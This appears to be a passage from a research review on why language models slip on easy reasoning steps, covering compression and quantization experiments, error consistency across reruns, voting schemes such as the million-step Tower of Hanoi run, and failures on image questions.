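Results on Checker Jumping also give Apple some support. When *LEAD* tested single moves in that puzzle, o4-mini got most of them right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time, even when the prompt included the method. Other models had trouble with mostly different moves. A general limit on length would not produce this pattern. A general inability to reason would not produce it either, because each model could make moves that another often got wrong.

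Apple's critics were right that some of the river crossings were impossible, and that failing to write out a solution is different from not knowing one. But as Apple's researchers claimed, reasoning models could not reliably carry out a simple, known procedure on their own, even at lengths well within their limits. These puzzles are not enough to establish the researchers' broader claim that the models lack general reasoning ability. The results also count against the simplest version of Karpathy's account. The models failed at the Hanoi puzzle even though it is ideal for reinforcement learning, because a program can check every move. He could answer that developers had little reason to train models on the puzzle, since a short program solves it better.

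### Whether people would do any better

Many people would probably make a mistake somewhere in 255 written moves, but the puzzle studies give no figures for people, so we can't compare them with the models. A person would normally have the disks in front of them, though, and would notice a large disk on top of a small one. Su and colleagues gave a model similar information by showing it the position after every move, but this did not help.

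Studies comparing models with people on easy questions have had mixed results. The best models scored higher than people on single attempts at Humanity's First Exam. In Li and colleagues' study of hidden requirements, Claude Opus 4.6 missed fewer requirements than the human raters, but it more often chose as if a requirement applied when it didn't.

The tests also contain human errors. Whoever wrote the GSM8K problem about cows lost track of the number of stalls within a few sentences, as a model might. Vendrow and colleagues found 26 wrong answer keys among about 3,060 questions in the 14 text benchmarks. They also compared their corrections with those of another project, in which 14 experts had reviewed questions from MMLU. Both projects had checked the same 100 high-school maths questions, and they differed on one, where an expert had changed a right answer to a wrong one. Apple's researchers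 published puzzles that were impossible to solve.

These people had time to check their work and were looking for mistakes or trying to avoid them, so machines are clearly not alone in making slips on easy material. But slips by different people don't show how often one person would repeat the same mistake. Gemini 1.5 Pro named the wrong event in over 85 per cent of the questions about what happened second. To find out whether people fail that consistently, researchers would have to give the same people many versions of the same easy question.

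## Do failures fall where compression discards information?

The compression view predicts that steps that depend on rare details of the training text will fail first, especially in smaller models. Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers shrank or damaged a trained model and recorded which abilities it lost.

### Compression during training and after it

Compression during training leaves some detail of the text out of the weights, while shrinking a finished model removes detail that the weights already stored. Engineers shrink models to make them cheaper to run. They can prune a model, deleting some of its weights, or quantize it, storing each weight with fewer bits.

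Quantization is a form of rounding. In the basic method that Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, describe, the software takes a group of weights, places 2^b evenly spaced levels between the smallest and the largest, and replaces each weight with the nearest level. The gap between levels is

s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

where b is the number of bits. If the weights in a group range from −0.75 to 0.75, the gap is 0.1 with four bits and 0.21 with three.

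Experiments of this kind can show which abilities a model barely has. If the first abilities lost are ones the training text rarely required, training probably gave them little of the model's capacity, as the compression view predicts. But such experiments can't show that an intact model fails because training discarded something, since they start from what the intact model gets right. A small model trained from scratch may also divide its capacity differently from a large model that has lost half its weights. And the losses may not be specific to compression, because any damage might remove the same abilities first.

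### Rare facts go first

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) compared compression with random damage on eight open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. For the random damage, they added noise to each model's weights, set some weights to zero, switched off neurons or removed whole layers. For compression, they used Wanda and SparseGPT, which prune weights, and GPTQ, which quantizes them. Engineers use these methods to shrink models, and all three use sample text to limit the harm they do.

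The 16 tasks included adding two, three or four two-digit numbers, naming capital cities, finding a code in a list of twelve, and copying a nonsense word. Ten tasks came from standard benchmarks. The researchers increased each kind of damage step by step and registered their main predictions before running the tests.

To test whether rare facts are lost first, they counted how often each answer occurred in Dolma, an open collection of text with 2.6 trillion tokens. They used only questions that the intact model answered correctly, and measured how often the damaged versions still did. In all eight models, capitals that appeared more often alongside their countries tended to survive more damage. The median rank correlation was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for a set of science questions. It was only 0.08 when the answer was a code in the prompt, which the model didn't need to have stored.

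Damaged models also sometimes named another capital from the test instead of the right one, and the capital they named was usually more common in Dolma. Their errors were fluent, and their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. This closely resembles Chiang's photocopier, which replaced one room's measurement with another's and printed it clearly.

These results support the compression view for facts, although the correlations are moderate and Dolma is only a stand-in for training data that most developers keep private. They also conflict with a study by Wu and others, in which compression seemed to spare obscure subjects. Wang and Bagci suggest that the results differ because Wu's team measured the popularity of the subject instead of the answer. In their own data, the frequency of the capital predicted whether a fact survived compression when they held the frequency of the country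 constant, but not the other way round. They didn't test this explanation on Wu's data.

### Small margins and longer sums

Whole tasks also failed in a consistent order. For each task, Wang and Bagci measured c, the share of the model's original accuracy above chance that remained, and fitted

c ≈ exp(−n × h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task. If a certain dose leaves 80 per cent of one task's score, it leaves 64 per cent for a task that is twice as fragile, because 0.8² is 0.64.

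Within a model, the tasks had nearly the same order of fragility under any two kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. Their order under the three compression methods was similar to that under random damage, with a median correlation of 0.875. Measurements of random damage could therefore forecast how much accuracy a compressed model would keep on each task. The typical error was 11 or 12 percentage points, compared with 20 or 21 for a forecast that assumed every task would lose the same share of its accuracy.

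One prediction failed because GPTQ, a quantization method, did not produce a similar order in different models. The median correlation between models was 0.095 for GPTQ, while the correlations for the two pruning methods were above 0.92. Within each model, the order under GPTQ still resembled the order under random damage.

The best guide to a task's fragility was its answer margin in the intact model. The margin is the average of

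log p(correct answer) − log p(best wrong answer)

over the task's questions. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model. Margins explained a median of 63 per cent of the variation in fragility, and in six of seven models they predicted it better than the intact model's accuracy did. A model can therefore score well on a task and still be close to failing it.

Wang and Bagci explain this with a simple argument. Suppose the damage shifts the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one by a random amount. A question survives as long as its margin is larger than the shift against it, so its survival depends on the ratio of the margin to the size of the shifts. Together with the formula above, this implies that fragility is proportional to a power of the margin:

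n ∝ margin^(−β)

In their data, β had a median of about 2 but ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 across models. At β = 2, halving a task's margin makes it four times as fragile, so damage that leaves 90 per cent of the score on the task with the larger margin would leave 66 per cent on the task with half that margin.

This argument is not specific to compression, and random noise in the weights had much the same effect as pruning. Raju and Netrapalli's theory of errors in attention has the same structure but uses a threshold instead of the margin. The shared order is therefore good evidence that some abilities are closer to failure than others, but only the link with frequency connects that order to the content of the training text.

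The sums are the part of the experiment most relevant to slips in reasoning. The models had to answer immediately, like the model that wrote the wrong total for eight terms in the DVD problem. Each additional number made the sums more fragile in all 20 combinations of model and damage that Wang and Bagci could compare. Longer sums may be rarer in the training text, which would fit the compression view. But the build-up of errors predicts the same result without any role for rarity. If a damaged model gets each addition right with probability p, it gets k additions right with probability

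p^k = exp(−k × (−ln p))

which is the fragility formula with n = k.

The most fragile format in the study was a trivial one in which the model had to write its answer twice, separated by a comma. Under random damage, tasks in this format were about eight times as fragile as tasks where the model chose from a list. Most of the errors broke the required layout. In 69 per cent of failures in this format, the damaged model could still answer correctly when giving the answer alone. Wang and Bagci tested four explanations based on the intact model's confidence, and none accounted for the result. Rare facts can't explain it either, because every format used the same questions.

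### A correct chain with a wrong sum

Another experiment caused an error very much like the DVD slip by removing weights that the model uses for few texts. To find these weights, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, estimated curvature, which is how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights change. They averaged it over about 20 million tokens. Changing a part of the weights that the model uses for many texts raises the loss on all of them, so that part has a high average curvature. A part used for only a few texts has a low average curvature, even if the model relies on it heavily for those texts.

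The researchers split each weight matrix W into simple components:

W = the sum of Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ over all pairs i, j

Each component detects one pattern, vⱼ, in the incoming vector and adds another, uᵢ, to the outgoing vector, with strength Cᵢⱼ. Its curvature is approximately λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ measures how strongly vⱼ occurs in typical inputs and λᵢ measures how strongly the loss responds to changes along uᵢ. In only three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, the researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

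Before the edit, the model could complete nearly all of a set of passages it had memorized from its training text. Afterwards, it could complete 3.4 per cent of them. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the edited model kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
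| Mathematics with arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy again fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78 per cent on the chief executives of companies, one of the rarer kinds of fact in the test, but barely changed on the largest cities of countries.

The losses in arithmetic matter more here because they show that a model can lose part of a procedure and still reason about a problem. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The intact model calculated 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. The edited model wrote the same reasoning but gave the total as 220.

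Removing rarely used weights is enough to cause a slip in an otherwise sound chain, but the intact model's slips may have a different cause. The intact model had those weights and added correctly. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't tell what the deleted weights contained. The model may have memorized individual sums, as the compression view would suggest, or it may have had a precise method that few texts require. Even a perfect method for adding would have low average curvature if sums were uncommon in the sample.

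The high scores for logical reasoning also need some care, because they depend on final answers. Merullo and colleagues give an example in which the edit corrected the model's answer to the expression "False or not (True) and False". The edited model correctly answered False, but it still evaluated "False or not (True)" as True along the way.

### Fewer bits in reasoning models

Neither of these experiments tested reasoning models, but Liu and colleagues quantized several, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. Reducing the weights from 16 bits to four lowered accuracy by only about 1.4 percentage points on average for the smallest model and 0.8 for one with 32 billion weights. At three bits, the smallest model lost more than 10 points and the 32-billion-weight model lost about 3.

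The table shows how many percentage points three models lost on maths problems. AIME consists of 120 problems from a demanding school competition, MATH-500 has problems of mixed difficulty, and GSM8K has grade-school word problems. The first two models had three-bit weights, and the third used four bits for both its weights and the results of its calculations.

| Model size | AIME | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
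|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 15.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 14 billion | 8.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 32 billion | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that quantization does more harm on harder problems, but this holds only if harm is measured as the absolute increase in errors. For the 7-billion-weight model, the share of wrong answers rose from 55 to 70 per cent on AIME, the harder benchmark, and from 8.6 to 11 per cent on GSM8K, a relative increase of just over a quarter in both cases. Neither measure shows more harm on easier problems.

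A harder problem also tends to need a longer solution, so a loss of accuracy on easy steps could appear as a failure on hard problems. To find out what went wrong, researchers have to examine the reasoning itself. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, using GPT-5 to classify the errors of a model with 1.5 billion weights on MATH-500. They adjusted GPT-5's instructions until it agreed with human annotators more than 95 per cent of the time.

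The full model got 72 of the 500 problems wrong. With three-bit weights, it got 265 wrong. Errors in which the model reached the right answer while reasoning but then abandoned it rose from 19 to 139. All other errors combined, including wrong calculations and wrong plans, rose from 53 to 126.

To see where the two versions differed, Lotfi and colleagues had both continue from the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token. They measured the difference as

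D = the sum of p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v)) over all tokens v

where p is the full model's probability and q is the quantized model's. The difference was largest, on average, for words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often start a new line of thought. It was smallest for mathematical symbols and formatting. It also rose with the full model's uncertainty about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

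We would expect this pattern from the margins. Suppose that quantization lowers the natural logarithm of a token's odds by 1. A probability of 50 per cent would then drop to 27 per cent, but a probability of 99 per cent would drop only to about 97. A model is usually nearly certain of the next token after "7 + 5 =", whereas a new sentence can reasonably begin in many ways.

When Lotfi and colleagues made 50 hesitation words less probable, the number of abandoned right answers fell by up to 58 per cent. So the compressed model could still solve many of the problems it got wrong, and losing bits had affected its decisions about when to stop more than its mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the compression view, in which a model with less room keeps fewer procedures intact. But the differences are averages, so a small one can hide an occasional large change at a single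 digit.

Wang and Bagci's shared order doesn't extend to long answers either. They compared noise with pruning in four models, using chains of thought for GSM8K, programming, following detailed instructions, and calling software functions. They had predicted that at least 75 per cent of the 16 combinations of task and model would keep roughly the same place in the order, but only 10 did. In three of the four models, GSM8K became more fragile under pruning than under noise. This limits the most consistent finding about what compression removes, because slips are most puzzling in long chains.

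### Whether training favours rules that compress well

The experiments so far shrank or damaged models after training. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tried to test compression during training. He asked whether a model trained on one correct and one wrong solution to each problem becomes more likely to produce correct solutions than wrong ones, and whether this happens because correct solutions are easier to compress.

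The idea comes from the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best model of some data minimizes

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the length of the model's own description and L(D | M) is the length of the data once the model is known. One short rule covers all the correct solutions. If the wrong solutions contain random errors, each needs a separate entry, so a good compressor should favour the correct rule. If they all follow one consistent false rule, they cost about as little to describe as the correct ones, and compression gives no reason to prefer either.

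Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on such problems and measured

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the total probability of all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent. Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one would be misleading. If errors can take ten equally common forms, the same model gives the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong one 5 per cent, so the correct solution wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for correct solutions.

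With random errors, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution a share of 59 per cent, while smaller models showed no preference on the same text. With a consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent at every size, and even closer to 50 when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. These results matched the prediction, but any theory in which models find random errors hard to learn would also predict them.

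To test compression more directly, he varied the length of the false rule. The rule multiplied two numbers correctly, then added a constant chosen from a table according to the first number. A longer table takes more space to describe, so a model that favours short descriptions should prefer the correct rule more strongly as the table grows. In the 86-million-weight model, the share was 55.6 per cent with one constant, 51.9 with four, 52.6 with 16 and 51.3 with 64. Krestnikov had claimed in an earlier version of the paper that the preference increases with description length, but withdrew the claim because of this result. He now treats compression as the motivation for his experiments, not a mechanism they have measured.

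Whether a model could predict the error did affect the share. In models with 474 million weights, the share was about 55 per cent when the wrong solution was chosen at random and 43 per cent when a digit in the problem determined it. A predictable error also takes less space to store, so this doesn't rule out compression. Krestnikov notes that the lower share could also reflect less confidence in the correct solution.

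The models also preferred the consistent false rule more often when more of the solutions followed it. When 60 per cent of the solutions did, a model preferred the rule in 72 per cent of comparisons, and this rose to 90 per cent when 80 per cent of the solutions did. Training therefore doesn't filter out a rule merely because it is wrong. This fits the shortcut view at least as well as the compression view, since a shortcut is a consistent rule that is usually right. All these models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the problems were artificial.

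### Failures that need no stored fact

The main difficulty for the compression hypothesis is that models fail at many elementary tasks that don't require recalling a fact from the training text, including the DVD sum and the running totals that Sinha and colleagues asked for. To explain these failures, compression would have to damage a common procedure, but common procedures should survive compression better than obscure facts.

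Defenders of the compression explanation could answer that a model may not have a single procedure for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found that some models use many narrow rules, each useful only for certain numbers. Compression could drop one of these rules and leave the rest, which would explain why a model gets some sums wrong and others right. If so, errors should be most common for combinations of numbers that are rare in the training text. For example, GPT-4 succeeded with the Celsius formula but failed with a slightly altered version. This explanation works less well for the DVD sum, because single-digit sums are very common.

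Lost information also can't easily explain why written reasoning helps with many failures, such as errors in running totals, because reasoning for longer usually won't supply a missing fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a case in which the open model gpt-oss-20b declined to answer a question after brief reasoning but, still lacking the facts, gave a confident wrong answer after longer reasoning.

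Krestnikov cites a 2024 paper by Huang and others that found that models' benchmark scores rise linearly with how well they compress text, which agrees with the result of Conklin and colleagues. Defenders of a more careful version of the hypothesis would expect this, because a model that compresses text well also predicts it well, so it has probably lost less of what matters.

### An experiment that could settle the question

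A direct test would vary how often a rule appears in training and how large the model is, then measure failures on that rule inside long chains of reasoning. The rule should be invented, so that no other text teaches it. For example, researchers could define an operation on two digits, a # b, as the last digit of a + 2b, except that the answer is b whenever a is 7. Then 3 # 4 is 1, because 3 + 8 is 11. But 7 # 4 is 4, although the main rule would give 5.

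The main rule could appear very often in every training text, while the exception appears 100 times in one, 1,000 in another and 10,000 in a third. Researchers would train models of several sizes on each text. They would then test the exception by itself and as one step in chains of 10, 100 or 1,000 familiar steps. To prevent earlier mistakes from affecting the result, they could supply the preceding steps already worked out correctly, as Sinha and colleagues did. The explanations predict different results:

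| Explanation | What failures on the exception should mainly depend on |
|---|---|
| Lossy compression | How rare the exception was, with larger models able to learn rarer ones |
| Build-up of errors | How many steps the model has to carry out itself |
| Shortcuts | Whether the training examples made the main rule fail often enough to matter |
| Tokens, attention and depth | How the problem is written and how much irrelevant text surrounds the step |
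| Uneven training | How much the model practised the exception after its initial training |

Compression and shortcuts would be the hardest explanations to separate, because training on a rare exception also does little to move a model away from the main rule. More training on the same text would help tell them apart. Pan and colleagues found that repeated passes through the data didn't teach a small model facts below its cutoff. If a model of the same size learned the exception after further passes, it must have had room for it, and the earlier failure would be a problem of learning rather than capacity. Filling the model's capacity with unrelated text would be a less reliable check, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that worthless text can interfere with learning even when there is enough room.

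An exception's rarity and the length of the chain could also combine to cause failures. A model might apply a rare exception correctly in isolation but miss it in a long chain, because training left the model only slightly favoring the correct answer and the surrounding text disturbs its calculation enough to change that answer. If this happened more often with rarer exceptions and in smaller models, compression would explain which steps are vulnerable to the noise that makes them fail in some contexts.

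Researchers have already done parts of this experiment. Pan and colleagues varied frequency and model size, but only for facts about invented people. Krestnikov varied how common a false rule was and trained models of many sizes, but he measured their preferences between solutions to short problems. His models with up to 86 million weights never answered a multi-step arithmetic problem correctly, so a test with long chains of steps would need models large enough to complete the familiar steps reliably.

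## Are the errors random or repeatable, and what removes them?

Running the same prompt many times can separate some of these explanations without training a new model. An error caused by noise or an unlucky draw should appear in only some runs. If a shortcut causes the error, the same cue should produce the same wrong answer nearly every time. If the error comes from lost information, the model should also keep failing, because every attempt uses the same weights.

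These predictions may not always hold. A model that has lost someone's birth date may guess a different date in each run, so its answers vary even though they are hardly ever right. And in Raju and Netrapalli's theory the noise depends on the input, so a model that answers immediately could make the same error every time it processes the same text. It therefore also helps to know whether the right answer is the model's most common answer, and whether that changes when someone rewords the question.

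### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error varies between runs. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently, but their method works for any task with a known right answer. They ran each model at least 30 times per question and split its error into two parts:

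error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the single answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = (sum of the variances over all questions) / (sum of the errors over all questions)

A value of 0 means that every error is consistent, and a value of 1 means that all the error comes from variation.

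Suppose a question has two options, and a model picks the right one in nine runs out of ten. If the right answer is written as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), the model's average answer is (0.9, 0.1). The bias² is the squared distance between this average and the right answer, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A wrong answer is at a squared distance of 2 from the right one and occurs in a tenth of the runs, so the total error is 0.2. The variance is the remaining 0.18, which is 90 per cent of the total error, and this share is the error-incoherence. If the model is right in only one run out of ten, the variance is still 0.18 but the total error is 1.8, so the error-incoherence is 10 per cent.

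With two options, the error-incoherence is the chance that the model gets a question right when asked again, if you start from one of its wrong answers picked at random. With more options, switching from one wrong answer to another also counts as variance, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the model is ever right. The example uses squared distances, one of three measures that Hägele and colleagues tried. Their main results use a measure based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and all three gave similar trends.

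A model can have a high error-incoherence and still make very few errors. A model that fails each of 100 questions in 1 per cent of runs has an error-incoherence of 99 per cent. A model that always fails five of the 100 and never fails the others has an error-incoherence of zero, although it makes five times as many errors.

### Longer runs and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included hard science questions, general knowledge, questions about AI safety and repairs to real software. In all settings, errors varied more between runs when the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

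Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could have caused this trend. To control for difficulty, the paper split the runs of each science question at their median length, and the runs of each software repair at their median number of actions. The longer runs had substantially higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Differences between questions can't explain this rise in incoherence. A run might still grow long because the model had already become unsure, but then we would expect the longer runs to be clearly less accurate too.

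The result fits the view that small errors build up over many steps, and an experiment with an artificial task supported this more directly. The researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a simple mathematical function. Error-incoherence rose with each step. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but as model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. This suggests that the models learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

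Model size affected the consistency of errors differently on easy and hard questions. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On the easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias and error-incoherence tended to rise, although this trend was noisy.

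So scale seems to remove random errors on easy questions first, which leaves repeatable errors as a larger share of the rest. Some of those may not be the model's errors. If the answer key is wrong, a good model will be marked wrong in every run for giving the right answer, and this looks like a repeatable error. Vendrow and colleagues showed that faulty questions are common in older benchmarks. Also, the easy questions here are exam questions with short solutions, and a short solution doesn't mean that nearly any adult could answer the question.

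### Sixteen right answers in a row

Repeated attempts can reveal only so much when a test reports only averages. On Humanity's First Exam, the five best models got about 97 per cent of single attempts right. If every attempt had the same chance of success, four in a row would succeed 88.5 per cent of the time (0.97^4) and sixteen in a row 61 per cent (0.97^16).

Kelly and colleagues report that these models average 85.8 per cent on family pass^4. A model gets credit for a family only if all sixteen of its answers are right, so this score should be compared with 61 per cent, not with the 88.5 per cent that the 4 in the score's name might suggest. The models can only have beaten 61 per cent because some questions were much harder for them than others.

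The family score doesn't show whether the errors on the hard questions are random, though. A model that always failed the same 3 per cent of the questions, about 16 of the 544, with no two in the same family, would fail 16 of the 136 families and score 88 per cent. A model that failed one attempt in five, at random, on 15 per cent of the families, and never failed elsewhere, would score 85 per cent. Both would get 97 per cent of single attempts right, and both scores are close to the reported 85.8. Asking again would usually correct the second model's errors but never the first's.

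The perfect family pass@4 scores would rule out the first model if the metric required at least one right answer to each of the four questions, but this is unclear from Faisal's description.

Results for each question would show whether the errors are random or repeatable. Each question was run six times. A model that failed at random one time in five would get all six runs wrong on only about 6 questions in 100,000, so six wrong answers to the same question would be strong evidence of a repeatable error.

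Rare random errors are much harder to find than repeatable ones. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt that shows no failures in a few samples may still fail sometimes. A model with a 3 per cent chance of error on a question has an 83 per cent chance of answering it correctly six times in a row. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure. A small test will therefore catch most repeatable errors and miss most random ones, which makes errors on simple questions look mostly repeatable even if random errors are more common in ordinary use.

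### The same question in other words

An error can recur every time with one wording of a prompt and disappear with another. Faghih and colleagues ran the same prompts repeatedly with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Correctness still varied between runs in 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of cases, because the systems that run the models don't behave identically each time. When the wording changed, correctness varied in up to 16.4 per cent of cases.

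They also compared two ways of using five attempts, this time with random sampling. Sampling one answer for each of five wordings, rather than five answers for the same wording, raised the chance of getting at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points. But it lowered the chance of getting all five right by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a larger gap between the effects of rerunning a prompt and changing it, in tasks where three models had to call software tools. The outcome varied across reruns of the same prompt on only 0.7 to 2.7 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. Changing the prompt moved the results 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning it did.

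Even if a model repeats an error in ten reruns of a prompt, that may be weak evidence about whether it can do the task. For example, Llama-3.3-70B's mistake about the card suits went away when Hergert and colleagues swapped two of the suits. If the weights lacked a necessary fact, the model should fail on every wording, apart from lucky guesses. An error that depends on the wording points to a shortcut, the way the text splits into tokens, or noise that depends on the input. Rewording alone can't distinguish these causes, but a shortcut is more likely if the error recurs whenever one particular cue is present.

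### What a vote removes

Voting makes a good test of cause because it removes random errors and leaves repeatable ones in place. Suppose a model makes a random error 1 per cent of the time. A majority of three answers is wrong only if at least two of them are, and the chance of that is at most

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003

or 0.03 per cent. If the model makes the same error in every run, all three votes go to the wrong answer. On a test of 10,000 questions, a model with a 1 per cent error rate starts with about 100 wrong answers. A vote among three would leave about three of them if the model were equally likely to fail on any question, and all 100 if it always failed on the same ones.

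Voting can even lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority answer is right 35 per cent of the time with three votes and 25 per cent with eleven. Bay and Yearick (2026) also warn in *When More Sampling Hurts* that drawing more answers can lead to a worse one.

Hägele and colleagues tested averaging, which is similar to voting. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, averaged the model's stated probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers, and compared the groups. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias stayed the same. For a question with a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging 32 answers would cut the total error from 0.4 to 0.11, and larger groups could not bring it below 0.1.

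The million-step Tower of Hanoi run is the most striking success of this approach. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and others gave each move to a separate agent. For each move, the system collected answers until one led by k votes, without counting replies that showed signs of being unreliable.

The effect of the voting rule follows from a standard result about betting games. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

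P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table applies this to the 1,048,575 moves that 20 disks require. It assumes the same accuracy on every move.

| Accuracy of a single vote | Lead needed for a 95 per cent chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 50% or less | no lead is enough | – |

Without voting, even a model with 99.9 per cent accuracy would have practically no chance of finishing, since it would make about a thousand errors. A lead of three votes is enough to make a perfect run likely. As accuracy falls, the number of votes needed rises slowly until accuracy is close to one half, when the method stops working.

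Several conditions made the run possible. The standard method gives the next move from the position of the disks and the previous move, so an agent doesn't need the rest of the history. Leaving the history out also prevents self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors lead to new ones. A move is short and exact, so the software can check whether two agents agree. Most importantly, the right move had to be the agents' most common answer at every one of more than a million steps, because a move they usually got wrong would almost certainly have ended the run. The success is therefore good evidence that the model's errors on the puzzle in this form were nearly all random.

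That last condition doesn't hold in Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, o4-mini usually got a few moves wrong even without any history to mislead it. If most of its wrong answers for a move are the same, a vote will choose the wrong move. Dividing the work into single steps can't fix these errors because they occur within a single step.

A research proof rarely meets these conditions. Its steps have no fixed size, each depends on much of what came before, and two correct versions of a step may share hardly any words. Hägele and colleagues add that an agent acting in the world usually can't go back to the same starting point and try again. When the final answer is a number, voting on it is still possible and would usually remove a random error such as a dropped sign.

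### Longer reasoning, larger models and tools

Longer reasoning removes many errors that come from doing too much in one pass, such as those in long running totals, but it can also make answers less reliable. Faghih and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with thinking turned on and off. For each MMLU question, they measured the share of wordings that a model answered correctly. Thinking lowered average accuracy by only 3 points, but the share rose for 25 per cent of the questions and fell for 32 per cent. The proportion of questions that the models got right in every wording dropped by 10.9 points. A long chain of thought has more points where runs can diverge, which may make some answers less stable.

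When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy went up, and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A larger budget gives the model more room on every run, which it may use to catch mistakes. This is compatible with their finding that longer runs are less consistent, because that finding compares runs that happened to differ in length under the same budget. That effect was much stronger than the benefit of a larger budget.

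Larger models make fewer errors of most kinds, so it is harder to infer an error's cause from the fact that a larger model avoids it. The larger model may retain detail that the smaller one lost in training, but it may also have less noise, better procedures or fewer bad shortcuts. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, which used school problems from GSM8K, moving to a larger model raised the share of successful wordings for 24 per cent of the questions and lowered it for 5 per cent. A larger model can therefore be less reliable on some simple questions even when it does better on the benchmark as a whole.

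Stronger models seem to have almost stopped making one kind of elementary error, writing a tool call in the wrong format. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* reports that such errors caused 30 per cent of the failures for Llama 3.1 8B, 7 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and less than 1 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the remaining failures, the call was correctly formatted but had the wrong content, which a format checker can't detect.

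Tools carry out procedures for the model. A model that can write a correct program for adding numbers doesn't have to add them itself, and the program makes no random slips. That is why frontier models could use code to solve most of the problems with long chains of dependent steps that they had failed without it. A program doesn't help if the model has misunderstood the question, because the program will then correctly compute the wrong thing. A calculator wouldn't help with the car-wash question either, because the distance is easy to compare and the model's mistake is to overlook the car.

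### The errors that return

Slips in long calculations are mostly random. The evidence is that variation increases with the length of reasoning and that voting succeeds on the Tower of Hanoi. The DVD sum may be another example, but we can't tell from one transcript whether the same model would write 32 again. Such a slip might also depend on the exact numbers. If so, rerunning the problem would reproduce it, and changing the order of the terms would probably remove it.

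Errors tied to a familiar cue are more often repeatable. Most of the models in Opper's test never got the car-wash question right, and Bhatia's small model gave its wrong moves such high probability that voting would only have confirmed them. But the cue doesn't always determine the answer, since some of Opper's models were right on some runs and wrong on others.

The clearest errors that persist despite extra effort occur on questions about images. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models three times each on 2,876 such questions. All eight failed 461 of them, or 16 per cent, in all three runs. Counting was the weakest ability. On average, a model answered only 16 per cent of the counting questions correctly at least once in three attempts. If the models usually counted correctly and only slipped at random, they would score far higher. Some of the 461 failures may be due to wrong answer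 keys or unclear pictures. The figure of 461 also predates the addition of GPT-6 Astra, which may have solved some of these questions.

Better models don't improve evenly on such questions. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored lower than Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colours, and no model led on every ability.

Models can still misread what is on a screen when they see the result of each action. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Misreading the screenshot caused 57.1 per cent of all failures, and misjudging depth was the leading cause for every model. Errors in carrying out the intended action caused only 7.4 per cent. In tasks where the models received a new screenshot after every action, and so could check each move before making the next, misreading still caused 85 of the 129 failures.

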